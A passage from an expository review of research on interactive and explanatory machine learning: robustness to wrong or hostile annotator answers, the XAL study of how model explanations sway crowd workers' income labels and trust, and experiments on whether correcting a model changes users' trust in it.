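An older result allows a far larger share of bad answers. In Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe's *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* (2017), the program proposes a complete model, such as a ranking of search results, and the user either accepts it or points out one mistake. Each answer is correct with probability $p$, which must be above one half. The remaining answers can be anything, including deliberate lies.

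If every answer is correct, the program needs at most $\log_2 N$ proposals to find the right one among $N$ candidates, because it can always choose a proposal for which any answer rules out at least half of them. If answers can be wrong, a single wrong answer could rule out the right candidate. The program therefore gives every candidate a weight and, after each answer, multiplies the weights of candidates that fit the answer by $p$ and the others by $1-p$. With $p=0.75$, a candidate that fits three of four answers has a weight of $0.75^3\times0.25\approx0.105$, nine times the weight of one that fits only one of them. A wrong answer lowers the right candidate's weight, but later correct answers restore its lead.

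The expected number of proposals is then about

$$\frac{\log_2N}{1-H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $H(p)$ measures how uncertain one answer is, from 0 for a user who is always right to 1 for a user who is right half the time. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, so a perfect user needs to see at most 22 proposals. The formula leaves out smaller terms and gives these numbers for less reliable users:

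| Share of answers that are correct | Proposals needed, approximately |
|---|---|
| 90% | 41 |
| 75% | 115 |
| 60% | 750 |

The method works only if the candidates can be arranged in a graph, with a link wherever a user's answer could lead from one candidate to another, so that every correct answer is a step along a shortest path to the right candidate. Rankings meet this condition if the user swaps two neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, because each correct swap leaves one fewer pair to fix. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe prove that no suitable graph exists if the user may swap any two items. Computation is also an obstacle, because 20 items can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways. The researchers suggest working with a sample of candidates, but leave open whether this is feasible for rankings when a constant share of the answers is wrong.

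Bad answers do less damage here because they come in randomly chosen rounds. A hostile annotator can choose what to say in a bad round but can't save lies for the most damaging moment, as the teacher in the secret-sharing proof can. This assumption fits a large crowd with some hostile members better than a single patient, hostile annotator.

### From rules to neural networks

All these proofs rely on a program that can contain the effect of a correction. In the rule lists, a false feature alters one rule, and the program can delete that rule. When a developer retrains a neural network on a mask, the correction changes weights that affect every prediction, so the mistake isn't held in one part that can be deleted. The key step in Sabato's proof therefore has no obvious counterpart in a network. A developer could keep each annotator's masks separate and retrain without a suspect batch, but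 the theorems give no limit on the harm in that case.

The teacher's answers are also more precise than a mask. "Has feathers" is true or false of a bird, while a mask around some snow could mean that the model should ignore these pixels, snow in general or the whole background. A program can check a feature against two examples, but it can't do this with a vague mask.

Dasgupta and Sabato also assume a single teacher who names the same feature whenever she separates the same two groups. If Ana separates birds from mammals by feathers and Ben does it by beaks, both are right, but the assumption fails. They note that finer groups can always restore the assumption, so honest disagreement between annotators raises $m$ and weakens the guarantee.

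The most important gap for explanatory interactive learning is that the teacher gives feedback only when the label is wrong. A program that correctly labelled a wolf because of the snow would get no correction, just as the condition about size remained in the horse rule. The limits apply only to wrong labels, so a program can meet them and still rely on wrong reasons.

The four papers on discriminative feature feedback report only one experiment, a run on 101 animals with a simulated teacher that was not hostile. They therefore do not measure how much harm hostile corrections do, or how well waiting, deleting or restarting works as a defence. The arbitrary masks of Friedrich and colleagues, which made one method collapse and left others almost unchanged, come closer to such a test. But a program placed those masks on irrelevant areas, whereas a hostile annotator would mark the digit itself.

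## Annotators labelling income profiles with the model's explanation in view

The theorems take the teacher's answers as given, but in practice what the program displays can change both a person's objections and her labels. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, measured this with 36 crowd workers who labelled income profiles while a model retrained on every answer. They introduced the term "explainable active learning" for active learning in which the model shows its prediction and an explanation with each query.

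The researchers measured how explanations affected people's labels, trust and workload, and recorded what people wanted to change in the explanations. They could not measure how well people spot a wrong reason, because they planted no shortcut.

### Three groups and a model at two stages

The profiles came from the Adult Income dataset, which describes 48,842 people in a census survey by age, gender, education, occupation and other attributes. Workers judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. The researchers had raised the original $50,000 threshold to account for inflation between 1994 and 2019. Workers were told that they were teaching a system to sort a company's customers by income.

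Each worker belonged to one of three groups of 12:

- The profile-only group saw a profile and labelled it, as in ordinary active learning.
- The prediction group also saw the model's prediction and judged whether it was correct.
- The explanation group saw the prediction with a bar chart of the reasons for it. They judged the prediction and also rated the explanation.

The prediction and explanation groups could add comments in their own words.

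Every worker answered 20 queries from an early model and 20 from a late one, in random order. The early model started with only two labelled profiles and an accuracy of 50% to 55%. The late model had learned from 200 more, all labelled correctly by a simulated user, and its accuracy had levelled off at about 80%. The researchers told workers that these were two configurations of the system. After each answer, the program retrained the model and tested it on a held-out quarter of the data.

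The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. To teach them a little about the subject, the researchers had them practise on 20 profiles and showed them the true answer each time. They also supplied a sheet listing the chance that a person with a given age, job or other characteristic earned more than $80,000. A program made the workers spend at least ten seconds on each query. Each worker earned $4, and the most accurate tenth received a $2 bonus.

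The task stayed hard even after practice. Workers' labels for the early model's queries matched the census in 65% of cases, and those of a research team member who knew the data well matched it in only 75%.

### Reading the bar chart

The model was a logistic regression, which adds up a contribution from each feature and turns the total into a probability:

$$z=b+\sum_j w_jx_j,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

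Here $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$ in the profile, $w_j$ is the weight the model learned for it, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the person earns more than $80,000. The constant $b$, which the display called the base chance, is negative because most people in the data earn less than that. The bar chart showed the base chance and the five largest contributions $w_jx_j$, with green bars for contributions towards the higher income and red bars for those towards the lower.

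Suppose the base log-odds of the higher income are −2.0, and the contributions are +0.9 for occupation, +0.5 for education, +0.3 for age, +0.1 for working hours and −0.4 for marital status. If the contributions of the features not shown sum to zero, the total is −0.6 and the probability is about 35%. The model predicts the lower income although four of the five features shown raise the probability of the higher one.

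One worker who saw such a case wrote that "literally all of the information points to earning more than 80,000". She could reasonably have concluded that the model's reasoning was faulty, when she had only overlooked the role of the base chance. Such an objection is a false alarm, and a training method that accepts it would make a sound model worse.

### Labels and the models they produced

The table gives each group's averages. Model accuracy, F1 and workers' accuracy are all measured against the census, and agreement is the share of a worker's labels that matched the model's predictions.

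| Model and group | Model accuracy after 20 labels | Change in accuracy (points) | Model F1 | Workers' accuracy | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, profile only | 67.0% | +13.7 | 0.490 | 66.7% | 55.0% |
| Early, prediction | 64.2% | +11.7 | 0.484 | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Early, explanation | 64.0% | +11.8 | 0.475 | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| Late, profile only | 80.4% | +0.1 | 0.589 | 54.2% | 47.9% |
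| Late, prediction | 80.8% | +0.2 | 0.587 | 58.8% | 55.8% |
| Late, explanation | 80.3% | −0.2 | 0.585 | 55.0% | 60.0% |

The groups' models improved by similar amounts, and Ghai and colleagues found no significant difference between them. Any difference would have been hard to detect with the late model, because its accuracy had already levelled off and 20 more labels could barely change it. The early model improved by about two points more with labels from people who saw only profiles, but a difference of that size could easily be noise in groups of 12.

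These results concern only labels. The program never used the ratings or comments on explanations for retraining, so the experiment can't show whether such feedback would have improved the model.

Workers agreed with the model more often when they saw more of its output. With the late model, the profile-only group happened to match the model's answer on an average of 9.6 of 20 profiles, and the explanation group matched it on 12. This looks like anchoring, but it did not reduce average accuracy, which was about the same in both groups (54.2% and 55.0%).

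Seeing the prediction alone raised annotators' agreement with the early model by 3.3 points and with the late model by 7.9. Adding the explanation raised it by another 4.6 and 4.2 points, respectively. Without the prediction-only group, the whole increase would have looked like an effect of the explanations.

Other label suggestions have a similar effect. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who saw a classifier's suggestions for tweets agreed more with one another and were more accurate. They still corrected many wrong suggestions, including 99 cases where the classifier had called an unrelated tweet a comment. *Closing the Loop* (2023) reports that language models' suggestions also shift annotators' labels for social media posts towards the suggested ones.

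### Explanations helped some annotators and misled others

Ghai and colleagues measured workers' task knowledge by their scores on the practice profiles. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, seeing the explanation made high scorers' labels more accurate and low scorers' labels less accurate (p = 0.03), a difference the average does not show.

The researchers then measured how many of the labels that matched the model's prediction were wrong. Explanations increased the share of wrong labels among low scorers and reduced it among high scorers (p = 0.05). The researchers found no such pattern in labels that contradicted the model. So the explanations seem to have misled low scorers mainly by making them more likely to accept wrong predictions.

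Suppose, for example, that a model wrongly predicts that a 45-year-old repairman earns more than $80,000, and the longest bar in the explanation is for his long working hours. An annotator who remembers from the practice round that repair jobs seldom pay that much sees that the model gave too little weight to his job. One who has forgotten this might accept the prediction because long hours are a plausible reason for a high income. She would have had less reason to accept it if she had seen only the prediction.

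This result surprised the researchers, who had expected explanations to help low scorers most. It counts against one of the main hopes for the method, that explanations will let people without expertise teach a model. A developer could give explanations only to annotators who do well on a short practice test, but nobody has tried this.

Ghai and colleagues suggest two other remedies, which the experiment did not test. People could label a profile before they see the explanation, or the display could show a few important features without revealing the prediction. Labelling first should protect the label from anchoring, but people would lose the time they save by merely confirming a prediction. Hiding the prediction might not work with this bar chart, because the colours of the bars hint at it.

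### Why the model's questions get harder

Anchoring is especially awkward in active learning because of how the algorithm chooses its questions. The program in this experiment used uncertainty sampling, the most common method, and picked the profile with the highest entropy:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 when the model considers both incomes equally likely, and falls towards 0 as the model becomes certain. A profile with a 50% chance of the higher income scores 1, the 35% example above scores about 0.93, and a profile with a 95% chance scores about 0.29. The annotator therefore mostly sees predictions that are little better than chance, so being swayed by them is unlikely to help her.

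The method helps the model learn, since a label on a profile it already classifies confidently would improve it little. But the method also selects profiles that are hard for people, more so as the model improves. A model trained on two profiles is uncertain about nearly every other profile, and its uncertainty has little to do with how hard a profile is for a person. The method may select a surgeon, whose income anyone can classify. After 200 labels, the model classifies surgeons confidently, and the method selects people whose job suggests one income level and whose education suggests another.

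If the late model's probabilities are accurate, half of the profiles to which it assigns 50% belong to high earners. A person who sees the same columns and weighs them as well as the model does will be right about half the time on those profiles, however carefully she reads them. She can do better only if she knows something the model can't represent. Logistic regression adds up each column's contribution, so this model couldn't learn that education matters less at some ages than at others, a relationship that one worker pointed out.

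The figures fit this account. Averaged over the three groups, workers' accuracy fell from 64% on the early model's queries to 56% on the late model's (p < 0.001). Fatigue can't explain the drop, because the order of the two models was randomised. Anchoring wasn't the cause either, because accuracy fell as steeply among workers who never saw a prediction.

Other studies of active learning found similar difficulties with other material:

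- Hachey, Alex and Becker, in *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task*, had people mark names in astronomy texts. On passages that an algorithm had selected, annotators agreed less with one another and spent longer per word.
- In *dopanim* (2024), people labelled photographs of animals that are easily mistaken for one another. Images that uncertainty sampling would select took them almost a second longer on average. A classifier trained on such images was more accurate for the same number of labels, but the researchers trained it on correct labels, not on people's.
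- In *On Using Active Learning and Self-Training when Mining Performance Discussions* (2017), 12 people labelled posts from Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, and agreed poorly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.126). The researchers blame active learning, which had served them nothing but borderline posts after the opening round.

The Stack Overflow researchers had no comparison set of random posts, so vague criteria could also explain the disagreement. But when two of the annotators later relabelled some of their posts, they repeated their own answers 90% and 80% of the time, while agreeing with each other only 58% of the time. This suggests that each had a fairly stable idea of where the border lay, but that their ideas differed, so more care wouldn't have fixed the disagreement.

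In explanatory interactive learning, people therefore judge explanations on the examples where they have the least idea of the right answer. Satriani and colleagues also got worse results from correcting photographs the model was uncertain about than from correcting those it was confident about. A better sampling method might consider how easily a person can judge the explanation, as Ghai and colleagues recommend, as well as the model's uncertainty.

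### Trust in a weak model and a strong one

After each set of 20 queries, workers rated on five-point scales how much they would trust the model in use, how satisfied they were with the task, and how demanding it was.

| Model and group | Trust | Satisfaction | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, profile only | 3.14 | 4.23 | 2.08 |
| Early, prediction | 3.83 | 3.69 | 2.71 |
| Early, explanation | 2.42 | 3.31 | 3.00 |
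| Late, profile only | 3.00 | 4.18 | 2.25 |
| Late, prediction | 2.71 | 3.63 | 2.67 |
| Late, explanation | 2.99 | 3.35 | 3.14 |

Only the explanation group trusted the late model more than the early one. Trust rose by 0.57 in that group and fell by 0.14 in the profile-only group, a significant difference (p = 0.03). Ghai and colleagues conclude that explanations support trust calibration and could help annotators judge when a model has learned enough for them to stop labelling.

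The effect comes entirely from the early model. People who saw explanations trusted the late model no more than the profile-only group did (2.99 against 3.00). So the explanations made people warier of a bad model but did not give them more confidence in a good one, which someone deciding when to stop labelling would need.

Uncertainty sampling may explain why the other groups missed the improvement. The late model was right on about 80% of the test profiles, but the workers never saw those. They saw profiles on which the model was uncertain, where its predictions may have looked no better than the early model's. A bar chart gives some evidence of progress even on these profiles, because the weights it shows become more sensible. This is a conjecture, though one participant who worked with the late model first did notice that the reasons then got worse.

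The figure of 3.83 for the prediction group looks like a misprint. It would mean that these workers trusted the weak model 1.12 points more than the strong one. The researchers don't mention this difference, though it would be bigger than the effect they report for explanations. An earlier draft of the paper gives 2.80, which fits the other results much better. Ghai's doctoral thesis, *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), repeats the 3.83.

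Simpler displays can also help people calibrate their trust. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), 196 participants rated two learners from percentages alone and trusted the better one more (t(195) = 9.73). The workers in the income experiment saw no percentages, so a line such as "54% sure" might have calibrated their trust as well as a bar chart did, with less reading.

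Experience with AI also affected trust. Workers who said they knew nothing about AI rated the model very highly when they saw only profiles, and more moderately when they saw explanations (p = 0.05). Without explanations, they had little basis for judging the model, because the profile-only display shows only which profiles the model selects for labelling.

### Workload and satisfaction

Participants in the explanation group reported a higher workload than those in the profile-only group, but the difference was statistically significant only among people with some experience of AI (p = 0.04). Ghai and colleagues suggest that these people examined the explanations more carefully. The extra work may instead have come from the extra questions, because only the explanation group had to rate an explanation for every profile. The study design can't separate the effort of reading explanations from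 the effort of rating them.

The direction of the workload result also changed between versions of the paper. The earlier draft, which analyses the same 36 workers, reports average workloads for the early model of 4.08 with profiles only, 3.29 with predictions and 2.91 with explanations. It concludes that judging a prediction, with or without an explanation, took less effort than labelling a profile unaided. Reversing the five-point scale by subtracting these averages from 6 gives 1.92, 2.71 and 3.09, close to the published 2.08, 2.71 and 3.00, so the researchers had probably read the scale the wrong way round and later corrected it. The published direction is easier to believe because the explanation group had more to read and answer, but the reversal is a reason not to rely on this result.

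For the early model, satisfaction fell from 4.23 with only profiles to 3.31 with explanations, and it fell by nearly as much for the late model. The drop was concentrated among people with a low need for cognition (p = 0.05). Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, which the researchers measured with two questions. People low in it also found the task more demanding than others did, except in the prediction group, where they only had to accept or reject an answer.

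Low satisfaction may make corrections worse if annotators who dislike the task stop reading the explanations. The experiment was too short to show whether this happens, since most people finished within 20 to 40 minutes. A developer who needs thousands of corrections might do better to show explanations for only some queries, or to show a simpler version that people can expand, which Ghai and colleagues propose.

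### What people wanted to change

The ratings of explanations contained some useful information. Workers rated explanations of correct predictions higher than explanations of wrong ones (F(1,11) = 14.38, p < 0.01), with both the early and the late model. The ratings would add little to the labels, however, if workers simply rated an explanation lower whenever they rejected the prediction, because the label already records the rejection.

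The researchers therefore split the ratings by whether the worker had accepted the prediction. When workers rejected a prediction, they tended to rate its explanation higher if the model had been right (p = 0.10). A good rating alongside a rejection might mean the worker is unsure, and the program could give that worker's label less weight. When workers accepted a prediction, their ratings did not distinguish right predictions from wrong ones.

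Explanatory interactive learning most needs people to object to explanations when they accept the prediction, since a correct answer can rest on a wrong reason. But the ratings can't show whether people would object in the right places, because the researchers compared them with the correctness of the prediction and had no reference answer for which features the model should use. If someone rightly gave a low rating to the explanation of a correct prediction, the analysis would count that as a failure to discriminate.

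The comments show what kinds of correction people would offer if a program let them say anything. The explanation group wrote 258 comments in 480 trials. The researchers set aside 45% of these because they contained too little information, such as a bare "I agree". This left 142 usable comments, or about three for every ten explanations.

| What the comment asked for | Comments | Share of usable comments |
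|---|---|---|
| Make a feature count more or less | 81 | 57% |
| Remove a feature, add one, or reverse its direction | 28 | 20% |
| Rank features against each other, combine them, or question the model's overall logic | 28 | 20% |
| Respond to a change in the explanation over time | 5 | 4% |

The 28 in the third row is what remains if each comment belongs to one type.

Ross and colleagues' penalty and CAIPI accept only feedback that a feature is irrelevant, which made up at most a fifth of the usable comments. People mostly wanted to say that marital status should count "somewhat less", without saying how much less. Turning this into a mask would delete a feature the person wanted to keep. EluciDebug's adjustable bars come closer to what these workers were asking for.

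Comments also covered few features, between one and four with a median of one. A worker who commented on one bar didn't necessarily approve of the other four, so a method that treats unmarked features as accepted would misread most of these comments. RES, the loss designed for rough masks, avoids this mistake for images by exempting unmarked pixels.

Seeing the model's explanations did change what people talked about. In the prediction group, most comments were about the person's job, as in "Craft repair likely doesn't pay more than 80000", though the job was often not the feature that most influenced the model's prediction. The explanation group discussed a wider range of features and reacted to those that surprised them, especially sensitive ones. One person asked why the model rated women negatively, and another asked how divorce could be a positive sign.

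Such objections are hard to classify as right or wrong. If the census records lower incomes for women, gender helps predict income, and removing it could make the model less accurate. A person may still think it unfair to sort customers by gender. Ghai and colleagues report that people differ on whether a demographic feature is fair to use. A developer has to settle that question before counting anyone's objection as a mistake.

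Nobody put these comments into a model, and the researchers argue against using them directly because they are vague and incomplete and vary from person to person. They also cite Wu and colleagues' finding that edits to a few features often fail to generalise, and they recommend checking one person's comments against another's. The later *Why does this query need to be labeled* (2025) instead has labellers give each feature a weight, which the program uses to choose which examples to ask about next. A poor weight would waste some questions but would not directly teach the model a false rule.

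### Twelve people per group

The experiment is small for the number of conclusions the researchers draw from it. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups gives the number of people needed in each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations:

$$n\approx\frac{16}{d^2}$$

With 12 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.15 standard deviations or more, which is very large for a study of behaviour. Detecting a medium difference of half a standard deviation would need 64 people per group. The finding that explanations did not change how much the models improved therefore rules out only a large effect. Comparisons within a person, such as trust in the early and the late model, are more sensitive.

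Detecting effects that depend on the kind of person takes even more participants. Only 11 of the 36 workers said they had no knowledge of AI, so each group had about four of them if they were evenly spread. Of the 25 with "experience", 19 reported only a little knowledge of AI, meaning that they knew basic concepts. The results on trust and workload that depend on AI experience therefore compare a few novices with people who mostly knew little more than they did.

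The number of tests is also a concern. For each outcome, the researchers started with a statistical model in which the group's effect could vary with training stage, task knowledge, AI experience and need for cognition, then dropped the terms that weren't significant. Comparing three groups takes two terms for each of these four factors, which makes 88 terms across the 11 outcomes. If none of the effects were real, about four would still reach p = 0.05 by chance. The researchers report seven, three of them at exactly 0.05. The outcomes are related, so this calculation is rough, but it suggests that some of the seven are probably false positives.

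Ghai and colleagues correctly predicted that explanations would help people calibrate their trust and that people with a low need for cognition would like explanations less. Results that confirm a prediction made in advance are less likely to be flukes. The finding about task knowledge is the most important one for choosing annotators, but it is the opposite of what they predicted, so it needs replication more than the others do. Label accuracy and the share of wrong acceptances both give it some support, but the two measures come from the same answers by the same 36 people.

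No direct replication seems to exist. Ghai's thesis reprints the experiment with the same participants. The label XAL now also refers to Luo, Yang and colleagues' method for training text classifiers, which adds rationales to active learning. Their paper, *XAL*, doesn't test how explanations affect annotators.

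## Whether correcting a model lowers people's trust in it

The workers who labelled income profiles rated the model's explanations, but the program never acted on their ratings. In explanatory interactive learning, people also correct the model, and doing so could change how much they trust it. This could in turn affect their corrections, because people may object to a sound model's good reasons once they have lost trust in it, or stop checking a weak model because they trust it too much.

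### Students who watched a model learn

Teso and Kersting expected explanations and corrections together to move trust in the right direction. Seventeen students from an introductory deep learning course filled in the researchers' questionnaire. They followed the training of a toy model that classified black-and-white 3×3-pixel images. An image was positive if both top corners were white, and the students knew this rule.

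Each student saw three training sessions of five rounds. Every round showed an image, the model's prediction and the label a knowledgeable annotator gave in reply. These were identical in all three sessions, and the model was wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two. The sessions differed only in the explanations, which highlighted the two pixels that mattered most to the model. One session had no explanations. In another, the highlighted pixels were the two top corners from the fourth round on, so the model seemed to have found the rule. In the remaining session, the highlighted pixels never settled on the corners. The table shows how many students answered "yes" after each session.

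| Question | No explanations | Explanations reach the rule | Explanations miss the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model learn to classify images correctly? | 65% | 76% | 29% |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Would you like to check it on 10 more images? | 82% | 71% | 41% |

Teso and Kersting conclude that explanations drive trust appropriately. With 17 students, the evidence is better for one half of this claim than for the other. The rise from 35% to 65% means that 11 students believed in the rule instead of 6. A sign test, which looks only at the people who changed their answer, gives at best

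$$p=2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^5\approx0.06$$

and that assumes that nobody changed in the opposite direction. The fall from 65% to 12% is a net change of nine students, and its p-value lies between 0.004 and 0.02 however the individual answers moved. So explanations that showed a wrong rule clearly lowered trust, while explanations that showed the right one may have raised it. Ghai and colleagues found a similar asymmetry among the workers who labelled income profiles.

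However, the students only watched sessions in which an annotator corrected labels but not explanations, so the questionnaire can't show how correcting a model affects the person doing it.

### Drawing boxes around missed faces

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) tested whether correcting a model lowers people's trust in it, using the face-finding task that Pesenti and colleagues later adapted. In research on human teams, people trust a leader more if she considers their input and less if she ignores it. Honeycutt and colleagues therefore expected people who corrected a model to trust it more if it then improved and less if it didn't.

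The researchers recruited 157 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 153 who could tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones at least 75% of the time. Participants reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs, 20 of which showed people. Boxes marked the faces that a supposed AI system had found, but the researchers had placed every box by hand. About half of the mistakes were boxes on things that weren't faces, and the rest were faces without a box.

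Half of the participants said only whether each answer was right. The others also corrected the mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds each time while it supposedly did so. In both groups, the model's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. Everyone saw 18 mistakes in 90 photographs.

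People who repaired the boxes estimated the model's accuracy as lower than people who didn't (F(1,147) = 6.99, p < 0.01) and trusted it less (F(1,147) = 7.61, p < 0.01). For two groups of about equal size, the second result corresponds to a difference of roughly

$$d\approx2\sqrt{\frac{F}{N}}=2\sqrt{\frac{7.61}{153}}\approx0.45$$

standard deviations, which is moderate. The effect did not depend on whether the model improved, and this contradicts what the researchers had expected. Participants had noticed the changes, because their ratings of whether the system had got better or worse followed its actual course closely. They just didn't reward an improving model with more trust.

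Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people may have remembered the model's errors better than its successes because correcting an error took more effort than accepting a right answer. They also mention that people may have resented the extra work. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. It also doesn't isolate the effect of correcting errors, because the people who drew boxes also believed that the system was learning from them and sat through the pauses. Any of these differences could have lowered their trust.

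### The drawing and the promise of an update

Six years later, the same researchers examined the parts of the design separately. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, report three experiments, with 107, 144 and 94 participants left after the same 75% check. The model was right 80% of the time in every round and never used participants' feedback.

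Their Experiment 1 returned to the face boxes and varied the drawing and the promise separately.

| | "Your answers go to the researchers" | "The system updates after each round" |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each answer right or wrong | data from 2020 | new participants |
| Judge it and repair the boxes | new participants | data from 2020 |

The promise had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the model was (F(1,103) = 0.17, p = 0.676), how much they trusted it, or whether they thought it had changed. People who heard the promise believed it, though not firmly, rating the statement that the system correctly used their feedback at 4.71 out of 7 on average.

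The abstract and the results don't match on the effect of drawing. Honeycutt and colleagues state in the abstract that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy on the image task, "regardless of whether the system accuracy improved". In the new analysis, however, they found no significant effect of feedback type on trust. They also describe the effect on perceived accuracy as not significant, reporting F(1,103) = 3.71 and p = 0.050, although that F value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.057. Drawing had a significant effect only on perceived change, where people who repaired boxes thought the model had got worse by more than the others did (F(1,103) = 3.95, p < 0.05). The claim about improving accuracy can only come from the 2020 experiment, since the model's accuracy never varied in the new ones.

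A p-value just above the threshold is not evidence that the effect is absent. By the rule of thumb applied to the income study, detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations takes about 79 people on each side. Experiment 1 had about 53, so it would have missed a true effect of that size roughly one time in three. But it can't confirm the effect either, or even its direction, because many of its participants were also in the earlier study. If the six groups of 2020 were about equal, these were some 50 of the 107 participants, and they made up the two groups whose contrast had already shown the effect. The evidence for lower trust therefore still comes mainly from the original 153 people.

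Everyone in Experiment 1 gave a lower estimate of the model's accuracy in the last round than in the first, although the model had not changed.

### A text model that seemed to improve

Experiments 2 and 3 replaced the photographs with passages from textbooks on computer science and history. A naive Bayes classifier, the type used in EluciDebug, predicted the subject of each passage, and the display listed and highlighted the five words that had contributed most to the prediction. The researchers deliberately gave the classifier visible flaws. They trained it only on the first 70% of each book, so its vocabulary lacked words that appeared only in later chapters, and they switched the weights of "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" so that these words counted towards history.

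Participants read three rounds of 15 passages in one of three groups:

- One group reviewed the answers for quality control and had no reason to think that the system would change.
- The second corrected wrong subjects and rated how relevant the five words were.
- The third did the same and also edited the list, choosing the words that mattered most and putting them in order.

Experiment 2 used crowd workers, who all saw the passages in the same order. Experiment 3 used computing students and rotated the order of the three blocks, because the order of a model's mistakes can affect how people judge it.

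Giving feedback made no detectable difference. Perceived accuracy, trust and the perceived relevance of the words were statistically the same in all three groups, in both experiments. For trust, the p-values were 0.431 and 0.226. (The second test has the degrees of freedom for 104 people, so it may include the ten whom the researchers say they excluded.)

Everyone also thought the text model was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. In Experiment 2 the estimates rose with each round, and the round accounted for about 17% of the variation by the researchers' measure of effect size. In Experiment 3, which rotated the order of the blocks, it accounted for 4.5%. Honeycutt and colleagues take this as support for the view that the fixed order did not cause the rise. The result does rule out order as the whole explanation, but the effect was much smaller, so part of the original rise could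 have come from easier passages at the end. The switch from crowd workers to students may also have contributed to the difference. The image experiment did not rotate its blocks, so a few conspicuous mistakes in the last round could explain why that model appeared to decline.

### Is it a matter of opinion?

The researchers attribute the contrast between the two tasks to subjectivity. Whether a photograph contains a face in a given spot is a fact, so a person who moves a box is correcting the model's mistake. Choosing the five words that best show a passage is about history is partly a matter of taste, so someone who edits that list may feel that she is teaching the system to think as she does. The researchers cite studies of recommendation systems, in which users adjust the results to their own preferences and tend to like having that control.

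The idea is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that their experiments did not vary subjectivity within a task. The two tasks differ in several other ways that could produce the same pattern.

The text task also had objective mistakes. For example, people who gave feedback had to correct the classifier when it labeled a passage about the French Revolution "computer science". They saw nine such errors in 45 passages, the same rate as in the photographs. If correcting an obvious error lowers trust by making the error more memorable, these corrections should have lowered trust too, unless editing words somehow cancelled the effect.

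Another possible explanation is that the two tasks required effort in different places. In the image task, people clicked once when the model was right but had to repair its wrong answers, so nearly all their work went into its failures. In the text task, everyone who gave feedback rated the words in every passage, including passages the classifier got right. Under the memorability account, the effect should be weaker in that case, whether or not the feedback is subjective. An experiment could separate the two explanations by asking people to redraw the box on every photograph, whether or not the model was right. If trust recovered, effort would be the better explanation.

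The text display also showed reasons, while a box around a face is mostly the answer itself, as Honeycutt and colleagues point out. There is some evidence that showing reasons would not be enough on its own to change trust. In *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), a study of an image classifier, people's trust fell sharply when the error rate went from 3% to 30%, but explanations made up of similar examples had no detectable effect on it. Lists of words could work differently from example images.

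Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) tested this more directly in *No Explainability without Accountability*, using two experiments with 180 crowd workers each. Participants imagined sorting their boss's e-mail and reviewed 20 messages that a classifier had labeled as hockey or baseball. Half saw the three most influential words highlighted, and half saw only the classifier's answer. Within each half, one group gave no feedback, one corrected the label, and one named three words that should matter. As in the face studies, the researchers never gave the feedback to the model.

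With a classifier that was right about 76% of the time, giving feedback raised trust and reduced frustration, while explanations lowered trust and increased frustration. The worst combination was explanations without a chance to give feedback. In that group, 73% agreed that using the model would frustrate them, compared with 50% of people who saw no explanations and could not give feedback, and 23% or 27% of people who gave feedback without seeing explanations, depending on the kind of feedback. With a classifier that was right about 95% of the time, asking people to name important words without showing them the words the model relied on lowered trust.

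Neither result fits the subjectivity account well. Whether a message is about hockey is as objective as the position of a face, yet feedback raised trust in the weak model. Naming the important words is subjective feedback, yet it lowered trust in the strong model. The comparison groups were too similar to explain why feedback raised trust in one study and lowered it in another. In both the e-mail study and the 2020 face study, people who gave the model no feedback still judged every item for the researchers, and nobody told them that the model would use their answers. The difference might come from where people spent their effort. In the e-mail study, people who gave feedback did so for every message, whether the classifier was right or wrong, while those in the face study did extra work only when the model made a mistake.

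There may also be no contrast to explain. Honeycutt and colleagues compare a task where feedback had an effect with tasks where it had none, but they never test whether the two effects differ. None of their three new experiments found a significant difference in trust between the groups that would suggest they do. With 48 people per group in Experiment 2 and about 31 in Experiment 3, the text studies could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations, respectively, so they could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in 2020. The opposite trends over time are the firmer finding, but they appeared in every group, regardless of the feedback people gave.

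None of these studies measured whether people give worse corrections once they trust the model less. They might check it more carefully, which would improve their corrections.

### Questions that hide a model's mistakes

In the cases discussed so far, people saw the model make mistakes at its true error rate. But in active learning, the algorithm picks the examples, and its choice can make the model look better or worse than it is.

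Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, describe how a model can look better than it is. For example, an animal classifier whose training included no white wolves may confidently label all of them "sheep". A method that asks a person about uncertain cases will not pick those photographs. It will keep asking about grey wolves and huskies until the classifier labels them well and gives sensible explanations. The person answering sees this steady progress and concludes that the model works. The researchers call this narrative bias, and they call the confident mistakes unknown unknowns.

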